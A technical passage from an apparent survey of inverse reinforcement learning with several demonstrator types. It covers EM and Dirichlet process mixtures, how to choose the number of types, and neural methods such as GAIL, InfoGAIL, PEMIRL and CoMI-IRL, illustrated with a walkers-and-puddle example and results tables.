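Instead, he tested whether the types helped to predict decisions that the algorithm had not been fitted to. Across the 53 students, the model with types predicted 79.5 per cent of held-out choices correctly, compared with 73.7 per cent for a single policy learned by the same method. When he fitted the model to the 24 students from 2021 and tested it on the 29 from 2022, the figures were 74.5 and 66.9 per cent. A model is much less likely to predict new people's choices well by accident than to reach a high likelihood on the people it was fitted to. But if the algorithm assigns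 a new student to a type using her whole record, it has already used the choices it is supposed to predict. A fair test would assign her type using only her earlier choices.

Better prediction also does not show that there are four kinds of student. The same procedure produced five clusters when fitted to the 2021 students alone, and two of those clusters had only two members each. Using several clusters can improve predictions even if tastes vary smoothly, because the clusters approximate that variation.

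Adding types does not always help, either. Islam ran the same comparison on three sets of hospital records, predicting the treatment decisions of clinicians trying to prevent septic shock. In the largest set, adding types raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.63 to 0.78. In one of the smaller sets, the score fell from 0.63 to 0.61. Islam attributes the mixed results to the smaller sets having too little data and too little variety in behaviour for separate policies to improve predictions.

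## Bayesian models and the number of types

With EM, the analyst has to choose the number of types beforehand and gets a single estimate of each reward function, with no measure of its uncertainty. Bayesian methods can relax both limits. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible reward function, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior after she observes behaviour. Some of these methods also infer the number of types, though that number is harder to interpret than it looks.

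### A shared prior over rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, do without types altogether. In their model each demonstration $i$ has its own reward function $r_i$, but all the reward functions come from one distribution, $\psi$, which the analyst has to learn:

$$\psi \sim \eta, \qquad r_i \sim \psi, \qquad D_i \sim P(D_i \mid r_i)$$

The hyperprior $\eta$ is a prior over $\psi$. A model with priors layered this way is called hierarchical. Each demonstration provides evidence about $\psi$, which helps to interpret every other demonstration.

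This gives finite estimates for the walkers whose estimates were infinite. Suppose the observer has learned from many walkers that half have a reward gap of 2.20 and half have a gap of −1.39. A walker who then detours on all three of three walks has a posterior mean gap of 2.16, and one who detours on none of the three has a posterior mean gap of −1.38.

The model also needs a link between rewards and behaviour, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf try two. The first is the Boltzmann model, with a prior on the reward function and another on the rationality parameter $\beta$. They fix the scale of the reward by requiring the rewards of all states to add up to 1, so if one person cares more strongly about everything than another, the difference appears in $\beta$.

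They consider the Boltzmann form awkward and hard to justify, so their second version has a prior on how close to optimal the person's policy is. The method first infers which policies the person might be following, without using rewards. It then finds the rewards under which each policy would lose less than $\varepsilon$ compared with the best policy, and averages over a prior on $\varepsilon$.

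For example, suppose a walker detours 90 per cent of the time. If she prefers the detour by a gap of $g$, she loses $0.1g$ per crossing compared with always detouring. If she prefers going straight, she loses 0.9 times the size of the gap compared with always going straight. An observer who is sure that she loses at most 0.1 per crossing can conclude that her gap is between −0.11 and 1. The Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ gives a gap of 2.20, and so a loss of 0.22 per crossing. The second version replaces one assumption about people's mistakes with another, but a limit on how much people lose may be easier to judge than a value of $\beta$.

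Sharing a prior helps most when there are many people and little data on each. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks with different rewards, and compared the first version of their method with a learner that imitated the demonstrator. The method's advantage grew with the number of tasks. In another experiment, with one 50-step demonstration per task, the hierarchical model again improved as tasks were added, while a model that assumed a single reward for all tasks slowly got worse. These conditions favoured the method because the true rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumes.

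### Letting the number of types grow

Learning a separate reward for every demonstration does not identify which people are alike. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, group trajectories into types as EM does, but without fixing the number of types $K$. They use a Dirichlet process prior, which is the limit of a mixture of $K$ types, with a suitable prior on the mixing weights, as $K$ goes to infinity. The model allows infinitely many types, but any finite set of trajectories can belong to only finitely many of them.

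The prior amounts to a simple rule for assigning one trajectory when the assignments of the others are known. Let $n_k$ be the number of other trajectories in cluster $k$, and $c_i$ the cluster of trajectory $i$. Then

$$P(c_i = k) \propto n_k, \qquad P(c_i = \text{new}) \propto \alpha$$

Each trajectory joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to the concentration parameter $\alpha$. A new cluster gets a reward function drawn from a base prior, such as a normal distribution for each reward weight. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of clusters before seeing any behaviour is about 3 for 12 trajectories and 8 for 2,000.

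No formula gives the posterior directly, so Choi and Kim draw samples from it, alternating between two steps.

1. For each trajectory in turn, the algorithm proposes a cluster using the rule above. It accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1, L_{\text{new}}/L_{\text{old}})$, where $L$ is the probability of the trajectory's actions under a cluster's reward function.
2. For each cluster in turn, it proposes a small change to the reward function and accepts or rejects that too, so that in the long run rewards appear in proportion to their posterior probability.

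The proposal in the second step is

$$r_k^* = r_k + \tfrac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla \log f(r_k) + \tau\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the prior density of the reward times the likelihood of the cluster's trajectories, $\tau$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The gradient moves the reward towards values that explain the cluster better, while the noise keeps the sampler exploring. This step only adjusts each reward slightly, whereas an EM iteration runs IRL in full for every type. In one comparison, the sampler converged in much less computing time than EM.

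Each pass produces one complete guess at the clusters and their rewards. After many passes, the share of guesses with three clusters estimates the posterior probability that the data contain three types.

### Reassigning one walker

Suppose there are eleven walkers, and each walker's three crossings form a single trajectory. Six walkers are in a cluster with a gap of 2.20, and four are in a cluster with a gap of −1.39. The eleventh took the detour twice and then went straight. Let $\alpha = 1$, and let a new cluster's gap have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

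| Cluster | Members, or $\alpha$ | Probability of her record | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 2.20 | 6 | 0.081 | 0.486 | 68% |
| Gap of −1.39 | 4 | 0.032 | 0.128 | 18% |
| New | 1 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 14% |

The 0.103 is the probability of her record, averaged over all the gaps a new cluster might have. If the sampler reassigned her repeatedly with everything else fixed, it would put her in the first cluster 68 per cent of the time.

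The sampler never has to compute that average. If she is currently in the first cluster and the sampler proposes the second, it accepts the move with probability $0.032/0.081 = 0.40$; otherwise she stays. If it proposes a new cluster, it draws a gap from the prior, perhaps 0.7. A walker with that gap detours 67 per cent of the time and produces this record with probability 0.148. That is higher than 0.081, so the sampler accepts and moves her to the new cluster, where she is the only member.

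No walker is of this type, but a mixed record fits an intermediate gap better than either true gap, and $\alpha$ allows for an extra type.

### A person of a new type

Keeping that possibility open is useful when a stranger arrives. After EM, a new person can only be one of the $K$ known types or some average of them. In Choi and Kim's model, the prior for a new person's reward, after $M$ earlier trajectories, is

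$$P(r) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M}\,P_0(r) + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{\alpha + M}\,\delta(r - r_k)$$

$P_0$ is the base prior, and $\delta(r - r_k)$ puts all its probability on the reward of cluster $k$. After ten walkers, the next one has a 1 in 11 chance of belonging to a new type, and after 2,000 the chance is 1 in 2,001. Her behaviour then updates these probabilities, so the shares in the table are also the posterior for a newcomer with that record.

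To save computation, Choi and Kim replace $P_0$ with a single point, the reward that best explains the newcomer's trajectory given the prior. This shortcut favours new types. For the walker in the table, the best point is a gap of 0.29. It gives her record a probability of 0.140 instead of the average of 0.103, so the new type gets about a third too much weight. With many features the bias can be much larger, because the best reward then fits far better than a typical one from the prior.

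### Results on grids, roads and a video game

Choi and Kim first tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid divided into 2-by-2 regions, with one reward weight per region. One move in five went in a random direction. They drew three random reward functions, generated 40-step trajectories from each, and repeated this for ten sets of rewards. With few trajectories per reward, their method and EM both clustered poorly and did no better than separate IRL on each trajectory. With more data, both outperformed separate IRL, and their method did better than EM whether EM had 3, 6 or 9 clusters.

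They then simulated three drivers on a three-lane highway. Two preferred to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and one in the right, while the third drove slowly and preferred to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three 40-step trajectories. The table gives averages over ten data sets, and a lower EVD is better.

| Method | EVD | Clusters found | EVD for a new trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
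| Separate IRL | 0.52 | none | 0.41 |
| EM, $K = 3$ | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, $K = 6$ | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did by far the worst when it was given the correct number of types. It found only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often merged drivers with different goals, which Choi and Kim attribute to local optima. Too few clusters can be worse than no clustering because merged drivers get a pooled fit, and more data would make that fit more precise without removing its bias. A separate fit from 40 steps is noisy but centered on the right reward.

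Three spare clusters made it less likely that a driver would end up without one. EM with $K = 6$ still had a higher average EVD than separate IRL, but the standard error was 0.57, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage of the Dirichlet process over separate IRL is clearer, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise found that, in a simulated grid, fixing the number of rewards too high or too low led to worse imitation than inferring it.

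The third test used the video game *Mario Bros*, with twelve trajectories from four players who differed in their taste for collecting coins and killing enemies. EM mixed up the coin collector's trajectories with the enemy killer's, even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet process put only one trajectory with the wrong player, but it produced five types because it gave one of the enemy killer's three trajectories its own cluster.

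### A maximum-entropy version

In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) changed both the choice model and the method of limiting the number of types. In their model, the probability of a whole trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward, whereas earlier models apply the Boltzmann formula at each step. They argue that the step-by-step formula distorts the probabilities of trajectories that pass through different numbers of choices. To limit the number of types, they add a term to the objective that favours concentrating the mixing weights on a few clusters.

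Their test came from a visit to a vegetable-processing shed, where workers had two ways of finding blemished onions. They either picked up and inspected each onion, or rolled several at once, which was faster but less accurate. The researchers simulated both techniques with a robot arm. Their method had lower errors than EM or Choi and Kim's method. It usually found two clusters, but found only one in a few runs. Using the rewards learned for rolling, the robot binned 6 of 12 blemished onions, compared with 8 for the simulated expert and 5 using Choi and Kim's method.

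The two fitted "reward functions" describe two ways of doing one job. A worker who rolls the onions wants the bad ones removed as much as one who inspects them. Even a correct count of types may therefore be a count of techniques, or of stages in a task. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses a similar mixture to divide demonstrations into simple subgoals, which are clearly not kinds of people.

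### Does the count settle on the truth?

The Dirichlet process need not find the true number of types, however much data it is given. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) shows this for a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves fitted to data from a single bell curve of the same width. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is one cluster goes to zero.

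*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) extended the result to many kinds of data, including counts like the walkers' detours. With a fixed $\alpha$, the posterior probability of the true number of types does not approach 1, however much data there is.

The prior on group sizes explains why. With $n$ walkers of one type and $\alpha = 1$, the assignment rule gives a prior probability of $1/n$ that all of them share a cluster, and a slightly higher probability, $1/(n-1)$, that exactly one is alone and the rest are together. So even with 2,000 walkers, the prior does not penalize splitting one off. The likelihood penalizes it only slightly, since one walker's record is only three choices, and for the walker in the earlier table a new cluster fitted better than either real type did. The posterior therefore keeps producing tiny extra clusters.

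These clusters matter less than the theorem suggests. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) proves that when the data come from $K$ components, the share of observations outside the $K$ largest clusters shrinks towards zero, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The number of clusters still grows in proportion to $\alpha \log n$, at least when $\alpha$ is large enough. The proofs cover components that have the same shape but different positions, such as shifted bell curves, and do not cover choices in an MDP. Still, they suggest reporting how many types hold a substantial share of people instead of the total number of types.

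Another remedy is to infer $\alpha$ along with everything else. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can make the inferred number of types converge to the true number. When there are several types, though, the theorem requires that no two of them can produce the same observation. Boltzmann choosers always violate this condition, because every type has a positive probability of taking every action.

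A more direct alternative is a finite mixture with a prior on $K$ itself. Miller and Harrison recommend this because the posterior then converges to the true number if the rest of the model is right. However, *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, when the components have even slightly the wrong shape, the posterior probability of every finite number goes to zero as data accumulate. The posterior can look settled at any one sample size, but a larger sample moves it to a higher number.

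In IRL, mixture components have the wrong shape when the choice model is wrong. If walkers act partly from habit, or treat near-identical paths as one option, a Boltzmann mixture will add types to make up for the error.

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, tested the Dirichlet process on 50 simulated data sets of 10,000 points, each with four overlapping clusters. It tended to overcount. But when they summarised the samples by a single representative clustering, using a suitable distance between clusterings, they got four clusters every time. They then fitted components that could not represent correlations in the data, and the same summary mostly gave seven. For an applied researcher, a poor model of behaviour is probably a bigger danger than the Dirichlet process's tendency to overcount.

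A correct count does not guarantee correct types either. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, ran a version of Choi and Kim's method on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects. With two types, it had three clusters after 300 passes but sorted all 20 trajectories perfectly after 500. With three types, it found the right number of types, but its assignments of trajectories to types scored only 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One type was supposed to seek blue objects, but the grid happened to contain none, so that type's behaviour overlapped with another's.

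### Information criteria and held-out people

Many researchers fit the model by EM for several values of $K$ and then compare the results. The likelihood alone cannot decide between them, because at its maximum it never falls when $K$ increases. Information criteria therefore charge for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for instance, is

$$\text{BIC} = p \log N - 2 \log L$$

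where $p$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of people and $L$ is the maximised likelihood. The analyst picks the $K$ with the lowest BIC. With $d$ reward weights per type, $p = Kd + K - 1$.

For the 2,000 walkers, going from one type to two adds two parameters, which increases the BIC penalty by 15, and raises the log-likelihood by 619, which improves the fit term by 1,238. A third type would increase the penalty by another 15 without improving the fit, because two types already reproduce the frequencies of all four records. Two types therefore give the best BIC. The Akaike information criterion has a penalty of 2 per parameter instead of $\log N$, so using it tends to result in more types in large samples. The usual derivation of BIC breaks down for mixtures, because a superfluous type has no well-defined reward, so the BIC penalty is better seen as a rule of thumb.

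Held-out likelihood avoids the need for a penalty. The analyst fits a model with each $K$ to some of the people and computes how probable the other people's records are under it. For the walkers, the two-type model makes a new walker's record about 36 per cent more probable, as a geometric average, than the pooled fit does. She has to hold out whole people, because otherwise a model's score depends partly on how well it has memorized individuals. This method selects the $K$ that predicts best with the data available, which may be lower than the true number of types if some are rare, or higher if the choice model is wrong.

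### When tastes vary smoothly

All of these methods assume that there is a true number of types to find. Suppose instead that the walkers' detour rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, so there are no types. Then a quarter of walkers will make no detours in three crossings, a quarter will make one, a quarter two and a quarter three.

Two equally common types with detour rates of 21 and 79 per cent produce exactly the same records. BIC would choose two types, and held-out likelihood would show no misfit, even with millions of walkers. When each walker makes three crossings, two types can reproduce the records from any distribution of detour rates.

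The population has no true number of types, so an analyst can't find one by collecting longer records. Reproducing the even spread exactly takes five types with nine crossings per walker and ten with nineteen. As the records grew, the analyst would keep finding new types even though the population had not changed.

A model with two types may still be good enough for choosing paths. A walker who detours 45 per cent of the time has a gap of −0.20, so choosing the wrong path for her makes little difference to her. The model is less useful for deciding whether the council should pay to fill in the puddle. The fitted "puddle-avoiding" type has a gap of 1.32, but 21 per cent of walkers dislike the puddle more than that.

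## Neural-network models with latent types

Most of the methods so far write a reward as a weighted sum of features that the analyst chose beforehand. With the features "puddle" and "cold", a weighted sum cannot describe a walker who minds puddles only in cold weather, because a puddle lowers the reward by the same amount on warm and cold days. The analyst would have to add "puddle on a cold day" as a separate feature. A neural network can learn such combinations from the data.

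The earlier methods also keep a table of states and recompute $Q$ for the whole table whenever a reward changes. This is practical for a grid of 25 squares but not for Hopper, a common test problem with a simulated one-legged robot. Hopper's state has 11 continuous measurements, and dividing each into ten bands would give 100 billion states. Mone and colleagues estimated that a Bayesian sampler with a neural-network reward and a planner inside it would need about 50 hours for one pass through 30,000 recorded steps. Katupilla and Lakshminath needed 500 passes on a small grid. When Mone and colleagues removed the planner to save time, the sampler's clusters were unrelated to the true ones on four of five robot tasks.

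### A classifier in place of a planner

Adversarial imitation avoids the table. Its best-known form is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL alternates between training two neural networks, a policy that acts in a simulator and a discriminator. The discriminator is a classifier that takes a state and an action and outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from the recorded people rather than the policy. The policy learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to people.

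Suppose the policy detours on 30 per cent of crossings, while the recorded walkers detour on 55 per cent. The best possible discriminator puts the probability that a detour came from a person at $0.55/(0.55+0.30) = 0.65$, and the probability for going straight at $0.45/(0.45+0.70) = 0.39$. Detouring therefore gets a higher reward, and the policy's detour rate rises. At 55 per cent both probabilities are 0.5, so the two choices get equal reward and training no longer changes the rate.

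At that point the discriminator no longer favours any action, so its output is useless as a reward function. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) gets round this by building the discriminator out of a reward network $f$:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

When $D$ settles at 0.5, $f(s,a)$ equals $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. For the walkers, $f$ is $\log 0.55 = -0.60$ for the detour and $\log 0.45 = -0.80$ for going straight. The difference is 0.20, the same as the reward gap from the pooled fit. In longer tasks, $f$ also includes some of the value of later steps. It then matches the true reward only under further conditions, which the anchored versions of the method discussed below are designed to meet.

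Both methods pool everyone's demonstrations. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) shows the effect in a driving simulator, using recordings of a driver who overtook another car sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The GAIL policy overtook on the right and then swerved suddenly to the left. GAIL's discriminator scores each state-action pair separately, so a policy can do well by matching most of the individual pairs, even if nobody drove the whole route that way.

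### Latent codes

InfoGAIL adds a hidden type to GAIL. At the start of each simulated trajectory, the algorithm draws a code $c$ from a fixed distribution, usually uniform. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ takes the code as an extra input, and the code stays the same until the trajectory ends.

This alone changes nothing, because the policy can ignore the code and still match the data. So Li and colleagues add a bonus for mutual information, which measures how much the behaviour reveals about the code. They cannot compute it directly, so they train another network, $Q(c \mid \tau)$, to recover the code from a trajectory $\tau$, and use the lower bound

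$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log Q(c \mid \tau)\bigr] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\tau)$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code, a constant here. (This $Q$ is unrelated to the value $Q(s,a)$.) The policy earns more when $Q$ can recover the code, so different codes come to produce different behaviour. To save computation, the version they ran recovers the code from one state and action at a time.

In one driving test, a person took a bend in the inside or outside lane, and in another, the person overtook on the left or right. Each test had 80 unlabelled trajectories and a code with two values. The codes separated the two ways of taking the bend almost perfectly. For overtaking, they matched the true side on 81.9 per cent of recorded moments, compared with 55.4 per cent for k-means and 90.8 per cent for a neural network trained with the true labels.

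But the bonus does not require the code to correspond to differences in reward. Suppose half the walkers always keep to the left of the path and half to the right, out of habit, regardless of whether they like puddles. A code that separates type A from type B, with detour rates of 90 and 20 per cent, carries 0.40 bits of information about each crossing. A code that separates left from right carries 1 bit, the most a two-valued code can carry. If the method learns the second code, walkers with either code value detour 55 per cent of the time. The model then matches the overall data perfectly, but its two types do not differ in how often they avoid puddles.

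Even when the code does track puddles, the bonus distorts the result. A discriminator that evaluates one crossing at a time constrains only the overall detour rate, which is 55 per cent. Codes with rates of 100 and 10 per cent also average 55, and they carry 0.76 bits, so they receive a larger bonus than the true rates. InfoGAIL's objective includes a second bonus, for random behaviour, which has the opposite effect. If the second bonus has the larger weight, both codes end up at 55 per cent. No choice of weights singles out the true rates of 90 and 20 per cent. A discriminator that evaluated all three of a walker's crossings together would largely fix this, because only the true rates reproduce the mix of records.

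Li and colleagues do not claim that the code is a preference. They list both expertise and preferences for different strategies among the reasons demonstrations vary, and they note that the same person may act differently in the same situation. For example, a driver who overtakes on the left may want the same thing as one who overtakes on the right.

The analyst also has to set the number of codes and how common each one is. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) derive a similar method in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* and note that allowing more code values makes the policy's behaviour more diverse. The variety in the output therefore depends on the analyst's choice as well as on the people in the data.

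### A few labels

In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) argue that codes learned without labels are unreliable. They cite a theoretical finding that no method can separate the underlying factors in data without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. They make three changes to InfoGAIL.

- They label between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the data, and train the code-recovering network to output those labels as well as the policy's codes.
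- They let the algorithm learn how common each code is. A random draw from a list of codes has no gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation that does.
- They use the unlabelled data too, by rewarding the network for classifying it confidently and in proportions that match the learned frequencies.

A second, continuous code allows variation in style within each labelled type.

Labels solve the problem of the two sides of the path. If the analyst labels 20 of the 2,000 walkers as puddle-avoiders or puddle-walkers, the first code has to track detours, and the second can record the side of the path. Learning how common each type is helps when one type is rare. If nine walkers in ten were type A, two equally common codes would have to split the type A walkers.

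However, the analyst has to know the types beforehand and can label only what she can see. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the labels were behaviours such as running forwards, running backwards and balancing. An analyst can easily label a walker as someone who avoids puddles, but to label the walker as someone who dislikes wet feet rather than someone who thinks the water is deep, she would have to ask the walker.

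### Continuous types from a single demonstration

InfoGAIL and Ess-InfoGAIL produce policies. To get a reward function for each type, Yu and colleagues put the code inside the reward. In their method, called PEMIRL, the reward $f(s,a,m)$ depends on a context variable $m$, which can be continuous, and a network $q(m \mid \tau)$ infers $m$ from one demonstration. Training maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_E(\tau \mid m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau \mid m)\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau \sim p_f}\bigl[\log q(m \mid \tau)\bigr]$$

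where $p_E$ is the distribution of the demonstrators' trajectories and $p_f$ is the distribution that the reward $f$ implies. The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to make the implied behaviour match the demonstrations. The second is the information bonus again, but with an important difference. It applies to the behaviour that the *reward* implies, so the reward itself has to change with $m$.

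The inference network replaces the E-step in EM. It outputs an estimate of the latent type immediately, without integrating over all possible types. Variational models of user preferences, discussed later, also use an inference network, but apply it to comparison data.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the method had learned goals or only movements. They gave it one demonstration of a route through a simulated maze to a target that had not appeared in training, then moved the barrier to the other side of the maze so that the demonstrated route no longer worked. The scores below are average returns, where closer to zero is better. The InfoGAIL variant had a similar network for inferring the code from a demonstration.

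| Method | Original maze | Barrier moved, same policy | Barrier moved, new policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, no types | −18.2 | not reported | −29.1 |
| InfoGAIL variant | −7.7 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | −28.9 | −9.0 |
| Expert | −5.2 | not applicable | −5.4 |

In the original maze, PEMIRL and the InfoGAIL variant performed about equally well. After the barrier moved, every copied policy failed, including PEMIRL's own, but a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward came close to the expert. InfoGAIL's discriminator could not serve as a reward because it had become uninformative by the end of training. AIRL had learned an average reward that suited no target. The results were similar for a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs, though PEMIRL earned less than half as much reward as the expert.

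This is much better evidence of a learned reward than imitation in an unchanged setting. But the "types" were only target positions and directions of travel, and the demonstrators were trained policies. A single route to a target clearly shows where the target is, while three crossings by a person reveal far less about her. PEMIRL also assumes that actions have the same effects for everyone, so it will misinterpret differences in skill as differences in what people want.

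### A shared network with separate heads

Giving each type its own neural network would take a lot of data, and different types usually have something in common. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues split the reward network in two. A base network turns the raw features of a state into a set of learned features, and a small "head" for each type turns these into a reward:

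$$R_k(s) = h_k\bigl(b(\phi(s))\bigr)$$

The base $b$ learns from everyone's trajectories, while the head $h_k$ learns mainly from those that probably belong to type $k$. For the walkers, the base might combine the depth of the puddle, the temperature and a walker's shoes into one measure of how wet and cold her feet will get, so each head would only have to learn how much its type minds wet, cold feet.

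The number of heads can grow under the same assignment rule as in Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process model. For each trajectory, the algorithm creates a spare head with random parameters to represent a new type. It then samples a type from the trajectory's type posterior, keeps the spare head if that type is the new one, deletes any type that has no trajectories left, and updates the networks. A second version saves time by proposing a type and accepting or rejecting it, as Choi and Kim do.

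The method doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum, but it still needs a known model of the environment and has to solve the MDP again for every type. It therefore suits problems with few states but complicated preferences.

### A common task and a personal part

A shared base network says nothing about what the types have in common. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, make it explicit by splitting each reward into a sum:

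$$R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + \alpha_i\,\tilde R_i(s,a)$$

$R_0$ is a task reward that everyone shares, $\tilde R_i$ is the personal reward of strategy $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight that the analyst sets. In their example, all tennis players want to win, but some like to rush the net and others prefer to wait for a mistake.

The split is not unique, because adding a function to $R_0$ and subtracting it from every personal part leaves everyone's total reward unchanged. To choose among the splits, Chen, Paleja and colleagues train all the networks together by AIRL with a penalty on the size of the personal parts. The penalty does not apply to $R_0$, so anything that several strategies have in common goes there.

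For the walkers, the total gaps are 2.20 for type A and −1.39 for type B. With a small penalty on the squares of the personal parts, the shared gap is the average of the total gaps, 0.41, and the personal parts are 1.80 and −1.80. The model would give all walkers a mild preference for the detour, even though type B walkers do not have one. If the data also contained a third strategy with the same gap as type B, the shared gap would be −0.19 and the "common task" would become walking through the puddle. The shared part is a common goal only if the people have one, so the method relies on the researchers' assumption that every demonstrator puts the task ahead of personal style.

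Where that assumption held, the split worked well. The researchers trained policies to balance a pole on a cart in 20 different styles, such as leaning slightly left or slightly right. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a single AIRL reward fitted to all the styles together. For the one-legged robot, which either hopped or crawled, the figures were 0.94 and 0.89. The personal rewards were less accurate. Across the 20 styles, their average correlation with the true ones was 0.78, against 0.64 for AIRL fitted to each style separately, a difference that was only just significant.

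These simulations favoured the method, because the researchers had created the styles by combining the task reward with a reward for being different, the same structure that the model assumes. They also tested the method with ten students, who guided a robot arm by hand to return table tennis balls with a push, a slice or topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83 per cent of the balls. The task reward averaged 1.48 on the demonstrated returns and 1.28 when the researchers edited the same recordings to make the return fail.

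In all these tests the method received the strategy labels, so it learned rewards for known types without inferring the types. The students were also told which stroke to play. Chen, Paleja and colleagues suggest adding a method that infers the labels, and using the personal part to represent people's mistakes. The formula barely constrains what the personal part represents, so it could be a taste, a habit or a lack of skill.

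### A latent level of altruism

The personal part is easier to interpret if the model gives it a definite meaning. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, do this for people who affect one another. When person $i$ acts in a group $g$ of $n$ people, her reward is

$$R_{g,i}(s,\mathbf a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \in g,\; k \ne i} r_k(s,a_k)$$

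where $r_i$ is what she wants for herself, $\mathbf a$ lists everyone's actions, and $\lambda_i$ is her level of altruism. At $\lambda_i = 0$ she ignores the others, at 1 she gives their average reward as much weight as her own, and below zero she wants them to do badly. The type is continuous, and the method is Bayesian and works on tables of states, without neural networks.

Watching one group is generally not enough to recover $r_i$, even if $\lambda_i$ is known. A walker who takes the detour with a friend may dislike wet feet herself, or may be taking it because her friend does. If she walks straight through the puddles with another friend who enjoys them, the second explanation becomes more likely. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each person appears in two groups that behave differently enough, their choices determine every $\lambda_i$ exactly and every $r_i$ up to a constant.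 The theorem assumes Boltzmann choosers with a known $\beta$.

Their algorithm infers policies before rewards, much as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's second model does. In random three-player games, its error on altruism was 0.02, where 1 is the error from guessing. When the same number of trajectories came from a single group, the error was 0.35.

An experiment in a simulated kitchen showed why the separation matters. Three chefs, all mildly hostile to one another, worked in pairs. The researchers inferred each chef's own reward, then built artificial partners with altruism levels from −8 to 8. Partners built with data from all three pairs behaved almost exactly like partners that knew the true rewards. When an existing method used data from one pair, increasing the partner's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner acted on a mistaken estimate of what the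 chef wanted.

The model assumes that everyone knows what the others want and that each person is equally altruistic towards everyone, but neither assumption holds in most kitchens.

### Clustering behaviour before learning rewards

The latent-code methods learn types and behaviour together, so a failure in one damages the other. Mone and colleagues separate the steps in CoMI-IRL, which first groups trajectories by similarity and then learns a reward for each group.

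1. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, turns each trajectory into a vector of 32 numbers. Training makes two slightly altered copies of one trajectory end up close together, and different trajectories far apart. It also brings together short segments of the same trajectory.
2. The algorithm links each vector to its nearest neighbours. If the resulting network falls into separate pieces, these are the clusters. Otherwise, a standard algorithm looks for densely linked communities, and the method chooses the settings at which the clusters are most stable.
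3. GAIL or AIRL runs on each cluster separately.

The analyst provides neither labels nor the number of types. Mone and colleagues compared the method with Ess-InfoGAIL on five simulated robots, using 100 demonstrations of each behaviour. Two robots had six true behaviours and the other three had three. Ess-InfoGAIL needs the number of codes to be specified, so they ran it with 3, 6 and 12 codes, and gave it labels for about 1 per cent of the data. The table shows normalised mutual information, which is 1 when the clusters match the true behaviours and 0 when they are unrelated.

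| Robot (true behaviours) | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 codes | 6 codes | 12 codes | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (6) | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher (6) | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker (3) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper (3) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah (3) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

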